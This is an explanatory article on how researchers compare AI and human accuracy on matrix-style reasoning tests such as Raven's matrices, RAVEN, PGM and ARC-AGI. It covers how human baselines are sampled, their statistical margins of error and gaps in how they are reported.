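# Comparing Human and Machine Performance on Abstract Visual Reasoning Tests

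## Matrix puzzles and the idea of a human baseline

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a family of intelligence tests made up of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a pattern of figures with one piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it. The psychologist John C. Raven devised the first version in the 1930s, and psychologists still use the tests to estimate how well a person reasons about unfamiliar material. Computer scientists have written programs to solve such puzzles since the 1960s, and more recently they have trained neural networks on large collections of computer-generated puzzles.

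Researchers usually judge a machine's performance by comparing its accuracy with that of a group of people, most often college students. That group's score is called the human baseline. What it means for a machine to exceed the baseline depends on how the puzzles work, what psychologists designed them to measure, and how far one wants to generalise beyond the people and puzzles in the comparison.

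### The parts of a matrix item

The most common form of matrix item in machine learning has 16 pictures. Eight occupy a 3×3 grid, with the bottom-right cell left empty. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) call these eight the context panels in their survey, *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (psychologists call them the item stem). The context panels follow one or more rules, often along the rows. The other eight pictures are the answer options. The correct option continues all the rules, and the other seven are distractors, wrong answers that resemble the correct one closely enough to tempt someone who has missed a rule.

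Here is a simple item in which every panel contains some dots and one arrow.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 dot, arrow up | 1 dot, arrow right | 2 dots, arrow down |
| Middle row | 3 dots, arrow left | 1 dot, arrow up | 4 dots, arrow right |
| Bottom row | 2 dots, arrow right | 3 dots, arrow down | ? |

In each row, the dots in the first two panels add up to the number in the third. One and one make two in the top row, and three and one make four in the middle row. The first two panels in the bottom row have five dots in total, so the missing panel must have five. The arrow makes a quarter turn clockwise from each panel to the next. In the bottom row it points right, then down, so it must point left in the missing panel. Some people work out the missing figure like this before they look at the options, while others try the options in the empty cell one by one.

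Suppose the eight options pair either four or five dots with each of the four arrow directions. A test-taker who finds neither rule and guesses has a 12.5% chance of being right. This is the chance level, and any accuracy figure for an eight-option test has to be compared with it. Someone who sees only the addition can discard the four options with four dots and has a 25% chance of guessing correctly among the rest. Someone who sees only the rotation has two options left and a 50% chance. A correct answer to one item is therefore weak evidence that the test-taker found every rule in it.

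The item does not state its rules or what would count as a good completion. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, point out that a determined test-taker could find a reason to choose any of the options. The accepted answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. Computer-generated items have a more definite standard, since the correct option is the one that fits the rules the program used to draw the grid.

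### The purpose of Raven's tests

Raven developed his first test while working with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, on the genetic and environmental causes of intellectual disability. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trace the format to the project's practical demands. The researchers had to test parents and children of all ages at home, at school and at work. The established intelligence tests took hours, some participants could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. Raven needed a short, wordless test that people could understand almost immediately.

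The theory behind the test came from Charles Spearman, with whom Raven had studied. Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. Raven's matrices target one component of *g*, the ability to make sense of confusing material and draw general relations out of it, which Spearman called eductive ability. The person giving the test may show which option is correct on a practice item but never explains why, because the test measures the ability to work out the relation.

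The oldest version, the Standard Progressive Matrices, has 60 items in five sets. Items get harder within each set and from one set to the next, and the early ones prepare the test-taker for the later ones. A person's score means little without other people's scores for comparison. Kunda (2020), in *AI, visual imagery, and a case study on the challenges*, gives approximate American averages of 26 out of 60 for eight-year-olds, 40 for twelve-year-olds and 49 for sixteen-year-olds. Random guessing would earn about 8.5, because the smaller puzzles in the first two sets have six options and the 3×3 puzzles have eight.

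Later revisions of the tests were shaped by the aim of ranking people against each other. The British War Office Selection Boards wanted a version that could separate candidates at the top of the range, and this became the Advanced Progressive Matrices. In 1962 the revisers cut its main set from 48 items to 36 by removing items that contributed nothing to the spread of scores. A harder edition of the standard test appeared in 1998 because rising scores had bunched the most able people near the maximum. An item that everybody solves does not help to rank people, however much reasoning it takes, so the surviving items are problems on which people differ rather than a cross-section of everything people can do by reasoning.

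Matrix tests attracted AI researchers largely because of their standing in psychology. Raven scores correlate strongly with scores on other intelligence tests, and Kunda describes the test as the best single-format measure of a person's general intelligence. She also values its range of difficulty, from problems that suit young children to problems most adults can't solve, and the evidence that people use both inner speech and mental images to solve them. Barrett and colleagues also chose matrix items because their rules are few and explicit, so an experimenter can control exactly which rules appear in training and which appear only in the test. But they recognised that heavy preparation can spoil an intelligence test even for people, because test-takers learn tricks that work only on that test, and that neural networks have a striking capacity for memorising.

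### The collections that made training possible

Raven's tests contain roughly a hundred original items, and their publishers try to keep them secret. The neural networks that researchers began training on matrices in the 2010s needed many thousands of examples, so several groups wrote programs that produce new items from a list of rules. Most of these rules come from a 1990 analysis of Raven's advanced test by Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell.

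Barrett and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM. Their program starts each item by drawing between one and four triples, each made up of a relation, a type of object and an attribute. The triple of progression, shape and colour, for example, yields a grid in which the shades of grey of the shapes change steadily in one direction. There are five relations:

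- progression, a steady increase along a row or column
- AND, where the third panel has what both of the first two have
- OR, where the third panel has what either of them has
- XOR, where the third panel has what exactly one of them has
- consistent union, where the same three values recur in every row or column in any order

The objects are shapes and lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. Only 29 of the possible triples make sense. Attributes without a rule either stay fixed or vary at random as a distraction.

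PGM comes in eight versions, called regimes, each with 1.2 million training items, 20,000 validation items (for checking progress during training) and 200,000 test items. The regimes differ in how far the test items depart from the training items. In the neutral regime, both use the same rules and values. In the extrapolation regime, the training items use only the lower half of the range of colours or sizes, and the test items use the upper half.

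RAVEN, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, is much smaller, with 42,000 training items and 14,000 each for validation and testing. It offers more visual variety. Yang and Kunda list its seven layouts, which determine where figures can appear inside a panel:

- Center, a single figure in the middle
- 2x2Grid, up to four figures in a grid
- 3x3Grid, up to nine figures in a grid
- Left-Right, two figures side by side
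- Up-Down, one figure above another
- Out-InCenter, one figure inside a larger one
- Out-In2x2Grid, a small grid of figures inside a larger figure

RAVEN's rules all apply across rows. An attribute can stay constant, change by a fixed step, follow an arithmetic rule (as the dots did in the example above) or take the same three values in each row in varying order. The attributes are number, position, type, size and colour, and number and position share one rule.

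Małkiński and Mańdziuk count an average of 6.29 rules per RAVEN item and 1.37 per PGM item. These figures make RAVEN sound more demanding than it is, because its total includes "constant" as a rule, whereas PGM does not count an attribute that stays the same. Each independent part of a RAVEN panel has four rules. Three of the layouts have one part and four have two, so the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7, or about 6.29.

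I-RAVEN, by Hu and colleagues, keeps RAVEN's context panels but replaces the answer options, because models had learned to pick the correct option in the original without seeing the context panels. Its program chooses three attributes of the correct answer, gives each of them one alternative value, and uses all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations as the options.

Zhang and colleagues tested people on their RAVEN dataset, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the resulting accuracy as 84.4%. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish a human figure for their PGM dataset because they thought it would mislead, since people come to such a test without prior experience, whereas their models had controlled training. In informal trials, people experienced with this type of test could score above 80%, while many newcomers struggled.

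### Four claims that a comparison might support

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of matrix items correctly and a sample of students answers 84%. One could draw any of four conclusions, each going further beyond what the researchers observed:

1. The model beat this sample of people on these items.
2. It would beat people in general on items of this kind.
3. It has the ability that the test measures in people.
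4. It will do well on other tasks that need that ability.

Psychologists who study testing have long held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this view to AI. A broad claim about a system usually rests on a chain of inferences. Each needs its own evidence, and the conclusion of one must be the starting point of the next. Two well-supported studies of "abstract reasoning" may have little in common except the phrase if one concerns matrix items and the other, say, planning experiments.

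Even the claim about this sample and these items holds only if the two scores are comparable. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 140 RAVEN items, 20 from each layout. For the image items they took the human figure from the original RAVEN study, so the comparison depends on their selection being about as hard as the items those people saw. They report that figure as 81.4%, three points below the one in the survey. With 140 items, a model score near 81% has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way, so a narrow win or loss against the human figure is uncertain.

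Human scores also depend on the testing conditions, which researchers often leave out. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, examined 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images, and found that about half gave no human score. They then tested people under several conditions. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The size of the effect may well differ for matrix puzzles, which were not part of this study, but human scores on those puzzles also have to come with a description of how people took the test.

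To generalize from one sample, researchers have to specify the reference population, the wider group of people whose ability the baseline stands for. The sample has to represent that population. The choice of population can change the result of a comparison. On Raven's test, for example, a score of 45 out of 60 would be above the average for twelve-year-olds but below the average for sixteen-year-olds. The items also need to be representative if the claim is about matrix puzzles of this kind and not just the ones in the test.

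A claim that the model has the ability itself requires a premise of another sort, about what the score indicates. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express it through a condition called measurement invariance. Let *X* be the scores on the items, ξ the ability that the test is supposed to measure and *g* the group a test-taker belongs to. The condition is that

F(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ = *y*)

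for every level *y* of the ability, where F is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know how much of the ability test-takers have, learning which group they come from tells us nothing more about how they will score. Psychologists check this when they compare, for example, speakers of different languages. Here the groups would be people and models.

Yang and Kunda make the stronger demand that the mechanisms behind the answers be the same or equivalent. They reason that psychologists first observed that people's performances on many tasks correlate, and then introduced "intelligence" as the name for whatever causes the correlation. A machine's answers may statistically match those of a group of people without being produced in the same way, so they need not have that cause. How strict the requirement should be depends on whether "ability" means a reliable capacity to solve certain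 problems or the particular capacity that people use.

Finally, predicting success on other tasks from matrix scores requires assuming that the two are correlated in machines, as they are in people. Correlations between Raven's test and other measures support this assumption for people, but whether anything similar holds for machines is disputed. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports doubts that an AI system with a high IQ-test score will show comparable ability outside the test, and a concern that developers who pursue such scores will train systems on one subtest at a time. Researchers can also test a model directly on the tasks they care about. Reynolds notes that such a study can be sound without using the original test score.

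## How human accuracy is measured with college samples

The human baseline of 84.4% on RAVEN depends on whom the researchers tested, which items they used, what the test conditions were, and how they converted the answers into a percentage. Such choices can change a result by several points, so if a model scores 90%, part of its lead may come from how the researchers tested people.

### The decisions behind a percentage

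Psychology departments often keep a pool of students who take part in studies for course credit, which makes them cheap to test. The main alternative is an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend that machine-learning researchers running such studies keep members of the research team out of the sample, because they already have ideas about how to do the task. They also recommend a small pilot to check that people understand the instructions and that the pay is fair. Pay can also affect the answers, because Mechanical Turk pays for each completed task and workers earn more per hour if they hurry.

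Participants may also get a practice item with the answer marked, so newcomers know what kind of puzzle to expect. If the experimenter also explains the rules, the test becomes easier because people no longer have to discover them. Cowley and colleagues recommend presenting the items in a random or balanced order so that practice and fatigue don't always affect the same ones. A matrix baseline collected this way gives people less help than Raven's test does, because Raven's puts the easy items first.

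No participant can complete all 14,000 test items in RAVEN, so researchers have to pick a few dozen. An experiment by Cowley and colleagues shows how much the selection can matter. Their 134 participants learned five classes of computer-generated objects from five examples each, saw one example of a sixth class, and then sorted new objects into the six classes. On the five well-practised classes, people were right 94.6% of the time in easy trials and 71.9% in hard ones, while an image-recognition network scored 92.7% and 79.6%. The network was about level with people on easy trials and almost eight points ahead on hard ones, so its overall lead depends on the share of hard trials.

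Matrix items also vary in difficulty. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe the Sandia matrices, an early generated collection in which items with one or two rules were about as hard as Raven's originals and items with more rules were generally harder. Cowley and colleagues suggest removing trials so difficult that participants might give up. This is a sensible way to keep people engaged, but it raises the human average, so the comparison with a model is fair only if the model's score excludes the same trials.

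Time limits, answer formats and extra attempts can all change the score. In the image-question study by Kang and colleagues, scores differed by 14 points overall between the easiest and hardest viewing conditions, and by 24 points on one benchmark. When they replaced two-option questions with the original versions, which had up to five options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Researchers who set a time limit must also decide how to count unfinished items. A student who attempts 30 of 40 items and solves 27 scores 90% on the items attempted and 67.5% on the whole test. Second attempts help people who have found some of the rules. In the earlier example with dots and arrows, someone who saw only the rotation would be certain to succeed with two attempts.

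Some participants click through a test without reading it. If 36 of 40 students do their best and average 84%, while the other four guess and average 12.5%, the mean for all 40 is about 77%. Excluding the guessers restores the 84%, but researchers have to identify them by something other than a low score, or they will also exclude people who tried and failed. They can use attention checks, which are questions that anyone paying attention would get right. Kang and colleagues kept online participants who failed at most two of eight checks, and 84 of the 100 passed all eight.

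The usual human baseline is the mean of individual scores. A researcher could instead grade the most common answer to each item, which scores the group as if it decided by vote. If five people each have an 84% chance of solving an item and their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right about 97% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because some items are hard for everyone.

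All these scores depend on the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine text benchmarks, mostly about social and everyday judgments. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they had to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Such a low score casts doubt on the key. Generated matrix items are less vulnerable to this problem because their rules determine the correct option.

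### The human figures for RAVEN and PGM

Małkiński and Mańdziuk break the RAVEN figure down by layout.

| Layout | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Center | 95.4% |
| Left-Right | 86.4% |
| Out-InCenter | 86.4% |
| 2x2Grid | 81.8% |
| Up-Down | 81.8% |
| Out-In2x2Grid | 81.8% |
| 3x3Grid | 79.6% |

They do not report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, what practice they had, which items they saw or how long they had to answer. Anyone who needs these details has to consult the paper in which Zhang and colleagues introduced the dataset.

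The percentages suggest the size of the study. All seven are within a tenth of a point of a multiple of 1/44. For example, 38 out of 44 is 86.4% and 36 out of 44 is 81.8%. If each layout had 44 answers, the total was 308, and the seven percentages would correspond to 261 correct answers, or 84.7%. The published mean of 84.4% would correspond to 260. The apparent difference in difficulty between Left-Right and Up-Down would be two answers. This is only an inference, and other designs could produce the same fractions, but it suggests that the baseline comes from a few hundred answers.

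There is even less human data for PGM, because Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish a baseline. They printed 18 sample items to give readers a sense of the difficulty, but simplified them to make them easier for people to see. The dataset uses ten shades of grey and ten sizes of shape, whereas the samples use only four clearly different values of each. Barrett and colleagues do not report how many people took part in their informal trials, or whether those people saw simplified items. If the participants did see simplified items, the scores above 80% among experienced solvers come from an easier version of the test than the one given to the models.

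Fine differences in size were a problem for the machines. On items with a single rule, Barrett and colleagues' best network solved 80.1% when the rule concerned the number of shapes and 26.4% when it concerned their size. People might also do worse with ten sizes than with four, more because of eyesight than reasoning.

### Sampling error from people and from items

A study tests a sample of students on a sample of items, and a different sample of either would have produced a somewhat different percentage. The standard error (SE) measures how much the percentage would typically vary from one sample to the next. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

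Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a solver answers *n* items once each and gets a proportion *p* of them right, the standard error from item sampling is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 84% correct on 140 items, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 140), or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 6 points, so the solver's accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be from 78% to 90%.

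When many people answer the same items, each item has a score of its own, the proportion of people who solved it. Let *s*ᵢ be the standard deviation of these item scores and *s*ₚ the standard deviation of the people's individual scores. With *n* items and *m* people, the two standard errors are

SE(items) = *s*ᵢ / √*n*

SE(people) = *s*ₚ / √*m*

Suppose that 25 students answer the same 40 items and average 84%, and that accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points both across students and across items. The standard error is 2.4 points from items and 3.0 points from students. The combined standard error is √(2.4² + 3.0²), or about 3.8 points, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 points. (This is slightly too wide, because some of the random variation in individual answers is counted in both.) Doubling the number of items would reduce the margin to 6.7 points, while quadrupling the number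 of students would reduce it to 5.5.

The study in this example has 25 × 40 = 1,000 answers, but they are not independent. A student who is good at the puzzles will tend to get many of them right, so 40 answers from one student carry less information about students in general than 40 answers from 40 students. Using *n* = 1,000 in the simple formula would therefore be a mistake. It gives a margin of 2.3 points, less than a third of the better estimate.

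Miller discusses the same problem in reading tests, where several questions concern one passage. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which includes an extra term for answers that belong together:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *ā*))

SE is the standard error calculated as if answers were independent, *N* is the total number of answers and *ā* is their average. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers, *a* and *b*, from the same cluster. A pair increases the clustered standard error when both answers are above average or both are below it. In one reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the correction. For a human baseline, each person's answers would form a cluster.

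Cowley and colleagues report a 95% interval of 94.3% to 94.8% for their participants' accuracy on the easy trials with familiar classes. For 134 people to produce an interval that narrow, the standard deviation of their individual scores would have to be only about 1.5 points. Cowley and colleagues presumably resampled single answers instead of whole people, which is an easy mistake to make and makes the human score look more certain than it is. Variation between people can't be estimated at all when the baseline is one person, as in a claim they cite that a classifier had surpassed human performance at labelling images.

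A claim about students and matrix items in general has to allow for error from sampling both, while a claim about only the items in the test can ignore item sampling. Suppose a model scores 90% on the same 40 items. Its standard error from item sampling is 4.7 points. Combining this with the students' standard error of 3.8 points gives a margin of error of about 12 points for the difference between them, so a six-point lead is well within the margin.

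When two solvers take the same test, Miller recommends a more precise method that calculates the difference between their scores on each item and then the standard error of those differences. An unlucky draw of hard items lowers both solvers' scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the subtraction. The method helps most when the same items are hard for both people and the model.

### What a student sample does to the mean and the spread

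A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not correct the bias from recruiting the wrong group. Testing 10,000 students gives a very precise estimate of how well students do, but if students perform differently from the general population, the estimate will still be wrong for that population.

Uttl, Violo and Gibson (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, pooled student samples that had taken the Wechsler intelligence tests between 1939 and 2022. They found that students' mean IQ had fallen by about 0.2 points a year, to 102 for today's undergraduates (the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15). They traced the traditional assumption that students average between 115 and 130 to data from the 1940s and 1950s, when few people went to university. Uttl, Sikma and Surjko (2026), in *University Students’ Average IQ Has Declined to the Population Average*, found means of 101 and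 103 in two large student samples that took other tests.

A student sample does not automatically raise the baseline, but averages differ a great deal between universities and between subjects. Uttl and colleagues used the admission-test scores of American school leavers in 2021 to estimate an average equivalent to an IQ of about 118 for those planning to study mathematics or statistics, and about 102 for those planning to study education. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability* gives an example of the difference between universities. A score of 1410 on the SAT admission test was the cutoff for the bottom quarter of students at Harvard and for the top quarter at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which is also selective.

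Average accuracy on matrix items can vary widely between samples labeled "college students." Suppose that the general population would average 76% on a set of items and that each extra IQ point adds one percentage point. Undergraduates with a mean IQ of 102 would average 78%, and a group with a mean of 108 would average 84%. Prospective mathematicians with a mean of 118 would average 94%, or a little less because nobody can score above 100%. A model that scored 90% would beat the first two student samples and lose to the third. The real relation between IQ and matrix accuracy depends on the items, and the Wechsler tests also measure abilities other than matrix reasoning.

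Selection also tends to narrow the spread of scores, because it removes more people from the bottom of the range than from the top. In the norms for the 2008 Wechsler test, the standard deviation was 13.1 points among people with one to three years of college and 13.9 among graduates, compared with 15 in the population. This narrowing, which psychologists call range restriction, reduces *s*ₚ and therefore the margin of error, even as the mean moves away from the population's. Selection also affects how a model ranks against people. In the example above, a model that scored 84% would match the average student in the middle group but would beat about 70% of the general population.

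Range restriction weakens correlations as well. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* describes how intelligence can seem unimportant for success among students simply because the students in a study differ so little in it. If the correlation in the population is *r* and selection reduces the standard deviation to a fraction *u* of its original size, the standard formula for the correlation in the selected group is

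*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.6 and the college figure of *u* = 13.1/15, the correlation falls only to about 0.55. At a university selective enough to halve the standard deviation, it would fall to 0.35. Researchers who use students to check whether a new set of matrix items measures the same ability as other tests could then reject a good set because the students' scores varied too little.

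### How well researchers document human baselines

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined human baselines, the human scores that researchers compare with those of large AI models. They reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation and recommended how to design, carry out and report a baseline. They then condensed these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons, including claims of superhuman performance. The common faults they name include samples that were too small and comparisons in which people and models did different tasks.

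Kang and colleagues found similar gaps in their audit of image-question benchmarks. More than a quarter of the reports gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Missing documentation does not prove that a study was careless, as Kang and colleagues point out, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether it was.

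Other lists of requirements overlap considerably. Cowley and colleagues ask for information about recruitment, experience with the task and variation between participants. Kang and colleagues want people and models to have the same items, options and scoring, and ask for details of the display and the number of participants per item. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, includes the number of participants, their qualifications, the resources they could use and any differences from the test the AI took. The table applies the main requirements from these three lists to the RAVEN figure, using information from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey.

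| Question about the baseline | Answer for the RAVEN figure |
|---|---|
| How many people took part? | Not given; the percentages suggest about 44 answers per layout |
| Who were they, and how did the researchers recruit them? | Not given |
| Did they receive pay or course credit? | Not given |
| Did they have practice or earlier experience with such puzzles? | Not given |
| Which items did they see? | Items from all seven layouts; their number and selection are not given |
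| Did people and models see the same items? | Not given; the models' scores come from the full test set |
| What were the answer options? | Presumably the eight in the original dataset, which I-RAVEN later replaced |
| Was there a time limit, and what was the display like? | Not given |
| Did the researchers exclude anyone? | Not given |
| How did they summarise the scores? | One mean, plus one for each layout |
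| How much did participants differ? | No standard deviation or margin of error |

The original study may fill some of these gaps, but people who see the figure in a results table, next to dozens of model scores, usually see none of the missing information. As the row on answer options shows, 84.4% is a score on the original RAVEN. The survey includes no human score for I-RAVEN, so comparing model scores on I-RAVEN with the 84.4% assumes that the new distractors are no harder for people.

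### When a rough baseline is good enough

A researcher might reply that a rough baseline is easy to collect and better than none. Many published human scores had a modest purpose. Kang and colleagues note that the scores they tried to reproduce were included only to show that people could do the tasks. A handful of participants is enough to show that. If three people independently choose the intended answer to most of the items, the items are solvable and the answer key is probably sound, whoever those people are.

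Kang and colleagues also tested people on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. The published human accuracy was about 99%, but their participants reached no more than 61%, even with only two answer options. This was probably because they could not zoom in, and some details were too small to make out on the screen. The 99% figure is still good evidence that people can answer the questions under suitable conditions, but it could be off by 38 points when used as a baseline for a model.

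A rough human baseline is also adequate when the gap is large. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' original paper scored 59.6% on RAVEN, almost 25 points below the human baseline. If that baseline did rest on 308 answers, its margin of error would be about 4 points, treating every answer as independent. Even if the true margin were three times as large, the population the sample represents would still be clearly ahead. A later model, SCL, scored 91.6%, about 7 points above the baseline. A 12-point margin would make that comparison inconclusive, and the unknown make-up of the sample adds doubt.

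Barrett and colleagues took the opposite view and gave no human figure for PGM. Their caution is partly justified, because figures are often repeated without their caveats. A 2026 benchmark still used the RAVEN figure as its human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows developers to omit a human baseline if they explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models.

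Measuring human accuracy better has a moderate cost. At the rate of about $15 an hour that Cowley and colleagues paid, testing 100 people for half an hour each would cost about $750, before platform fees, ethical review and the researchers' own time. Experts would cost far more, but matrix puzzles do not require them. Researchers who can afford only ten students can still report, at no extra cost, the number of students, how they were recruited and what they saw.

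## Which people the baseline stands for

Even after a careful study, researchers have to choose which human score to use as the baseline. Suppose five people attempt the same ten puzzles and solve nine, seven, six, five and three of them. Their average is 60%, and the best individual scores 90%. If at least one of the five solved each puzzle, the panel as a whole scores 100%. A model that solves eight puzzles beats the average and four of the five people, but scores below the best person and the panel. A percentile extends the comparison with individuals to a whole population by giving the share of people who score lower than the model.

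Any of these numbers can appear in a results table under the word "human". The ARC puzzles show how far apart they can be.

### One person's 98% and the crowd's 64%

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People draw the answer cell by cell rather than choosing from options, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now calls this collection ARC-AGI-1 and has released two successors. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

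The foundation's leaderboard listed a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1. Two people had attempted the 100 private puzzles. One solved 97 and the other 98, and between them they solved all 100. The 98% is therefore the better of two scores. The foundation gave no details that would show which population these two people represent.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) came much closer to measuring average performance. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five random puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit. Participants solved 76.2% of the training puzzles on average, but 64.2% of those in the harder public evaluation set. About a quarter of the people working on the evaluation set dropped out before finishing. The average for that set would have been 55.9% if they had failed every remaining puzzle and 68.9% if they had solved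 them all.

The human baseline also depends on how many attempts are allowed. People solved 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles on the first attempt and 60.2% within two. Official ARC scoring allows two attempts, so 60.2% is the fairer figure to compare with a model's score.

About ten people attempted each evaluation puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The same data therefore give a human score of 64% if one averages the participants' scores, or 99% if one counts every puzzle that anyone solved.

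The average also hides large differences between people. If every participant had the same 64.2% chance of solving each puzzle, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. In fact, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none, although both extremes are more common because some of these people dropped out after one or two puzzles. But five puzzles are too few to identify the best individual, since someone who can solve 80% of such puzzles has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score on five.

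### How a panel reaches 100%

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The foundation tested about 400 people in person and listed the human score as 100%. Here, 100% meant that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle, usually nine or ten, solved it within two attempts. The foundation left out puzzles that did not meet this standard, so the score had to be 100%.

A puzzle can meet the standard even if most people fail it. If each person has a probability *p* of solving a puzzle, and *n* people try it independently, the probability that at least two succeed is

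1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance that at least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

A puzzle that half the population can't solve will almost always pass. About a quarter of the puzzles that only one person in ten can solve will also pass, if the designers include such puzzles in the pool. The ones that pass do so partly by luck, and a new group of ten would probably do worse on them.

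The average human score on ARC-AGI-2 was far below 100%. The foundation scores commercial AI models on a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to the companies' servers. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of these puzzles. Since at least nine people typically tried each one, the average score was at most about 53% (4.8 / 9). It could be lower, because roughly a third of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have more than one grid to complete, and people who completed just one counted as having solved the puzzle. The foundation's technical paper also gives an average of 75%, but this covers all the puzzles, including a large and easier training set.

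### The human study behind ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small video games called environments, each with several levels. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. More than 1,200 people had played an online preview, but the foundation did not use their results for scoring. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains, some of them may have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded game might not have been the first one they played.

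ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) describes a controlled study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received about $130, plus $5 for each environment they completed. They had one attempt at each environment and had never seen it before. The April 20 version of ARC Prize's technical paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the number of participants as 486 and does not explain the difference.

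The foundation released results for 342 attempts at the 25 public environments. Players completed every level in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. One environment accounts for 54 of the attempts but only 15 of the completions, and giving each environment equal weight raises the rate to 45%. All ten players who tried the easiest environment completed it, but only two of 14 completed the hardest. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half the players finished. All 25 still count as solvable by humans because at least two people completed each one.

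The 42% probably understates what people could do if they persisted. The organisers asked players to stop after about 20 minutes, yet half of the failed attempts lasted less than six. Players earned $5 for each success in a session of fixed length, so it made sense to leave a hard game and try another. Many players also came close to finishing. In one environment with ten levels, four of the 11 players completed all ten and another four completed nine. On the other hand, the foundation had already excluded sessions in which people made little effort, and it designed the public environments to be easier than the private ones it uses for official scores.

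### The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. An action is a move that affects the game, so time spent thinking is free. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline, in actions, and *a* the number of actions the model took. The level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

A model that matches the baseline scores 100% for the level. ARC Prize gives the example of a baseline of 10 actions, for which a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The square is there to penalise models that find the solution by trying everything. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the text of the paper and the official documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

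Later levels count for more. If an environment has *n* levels and the model completes the first *k*, the environment score is

*E* = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

where *S* is zero for any level the model did not complete. The first term is a ceiling. A model that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those four levels, it scores 16.7%. The total score is the average over all environments.

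The value of *h* depends on which player sets it. At launch, it came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level, explaining that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very low baseline partly rewarded luck. It also raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100%.

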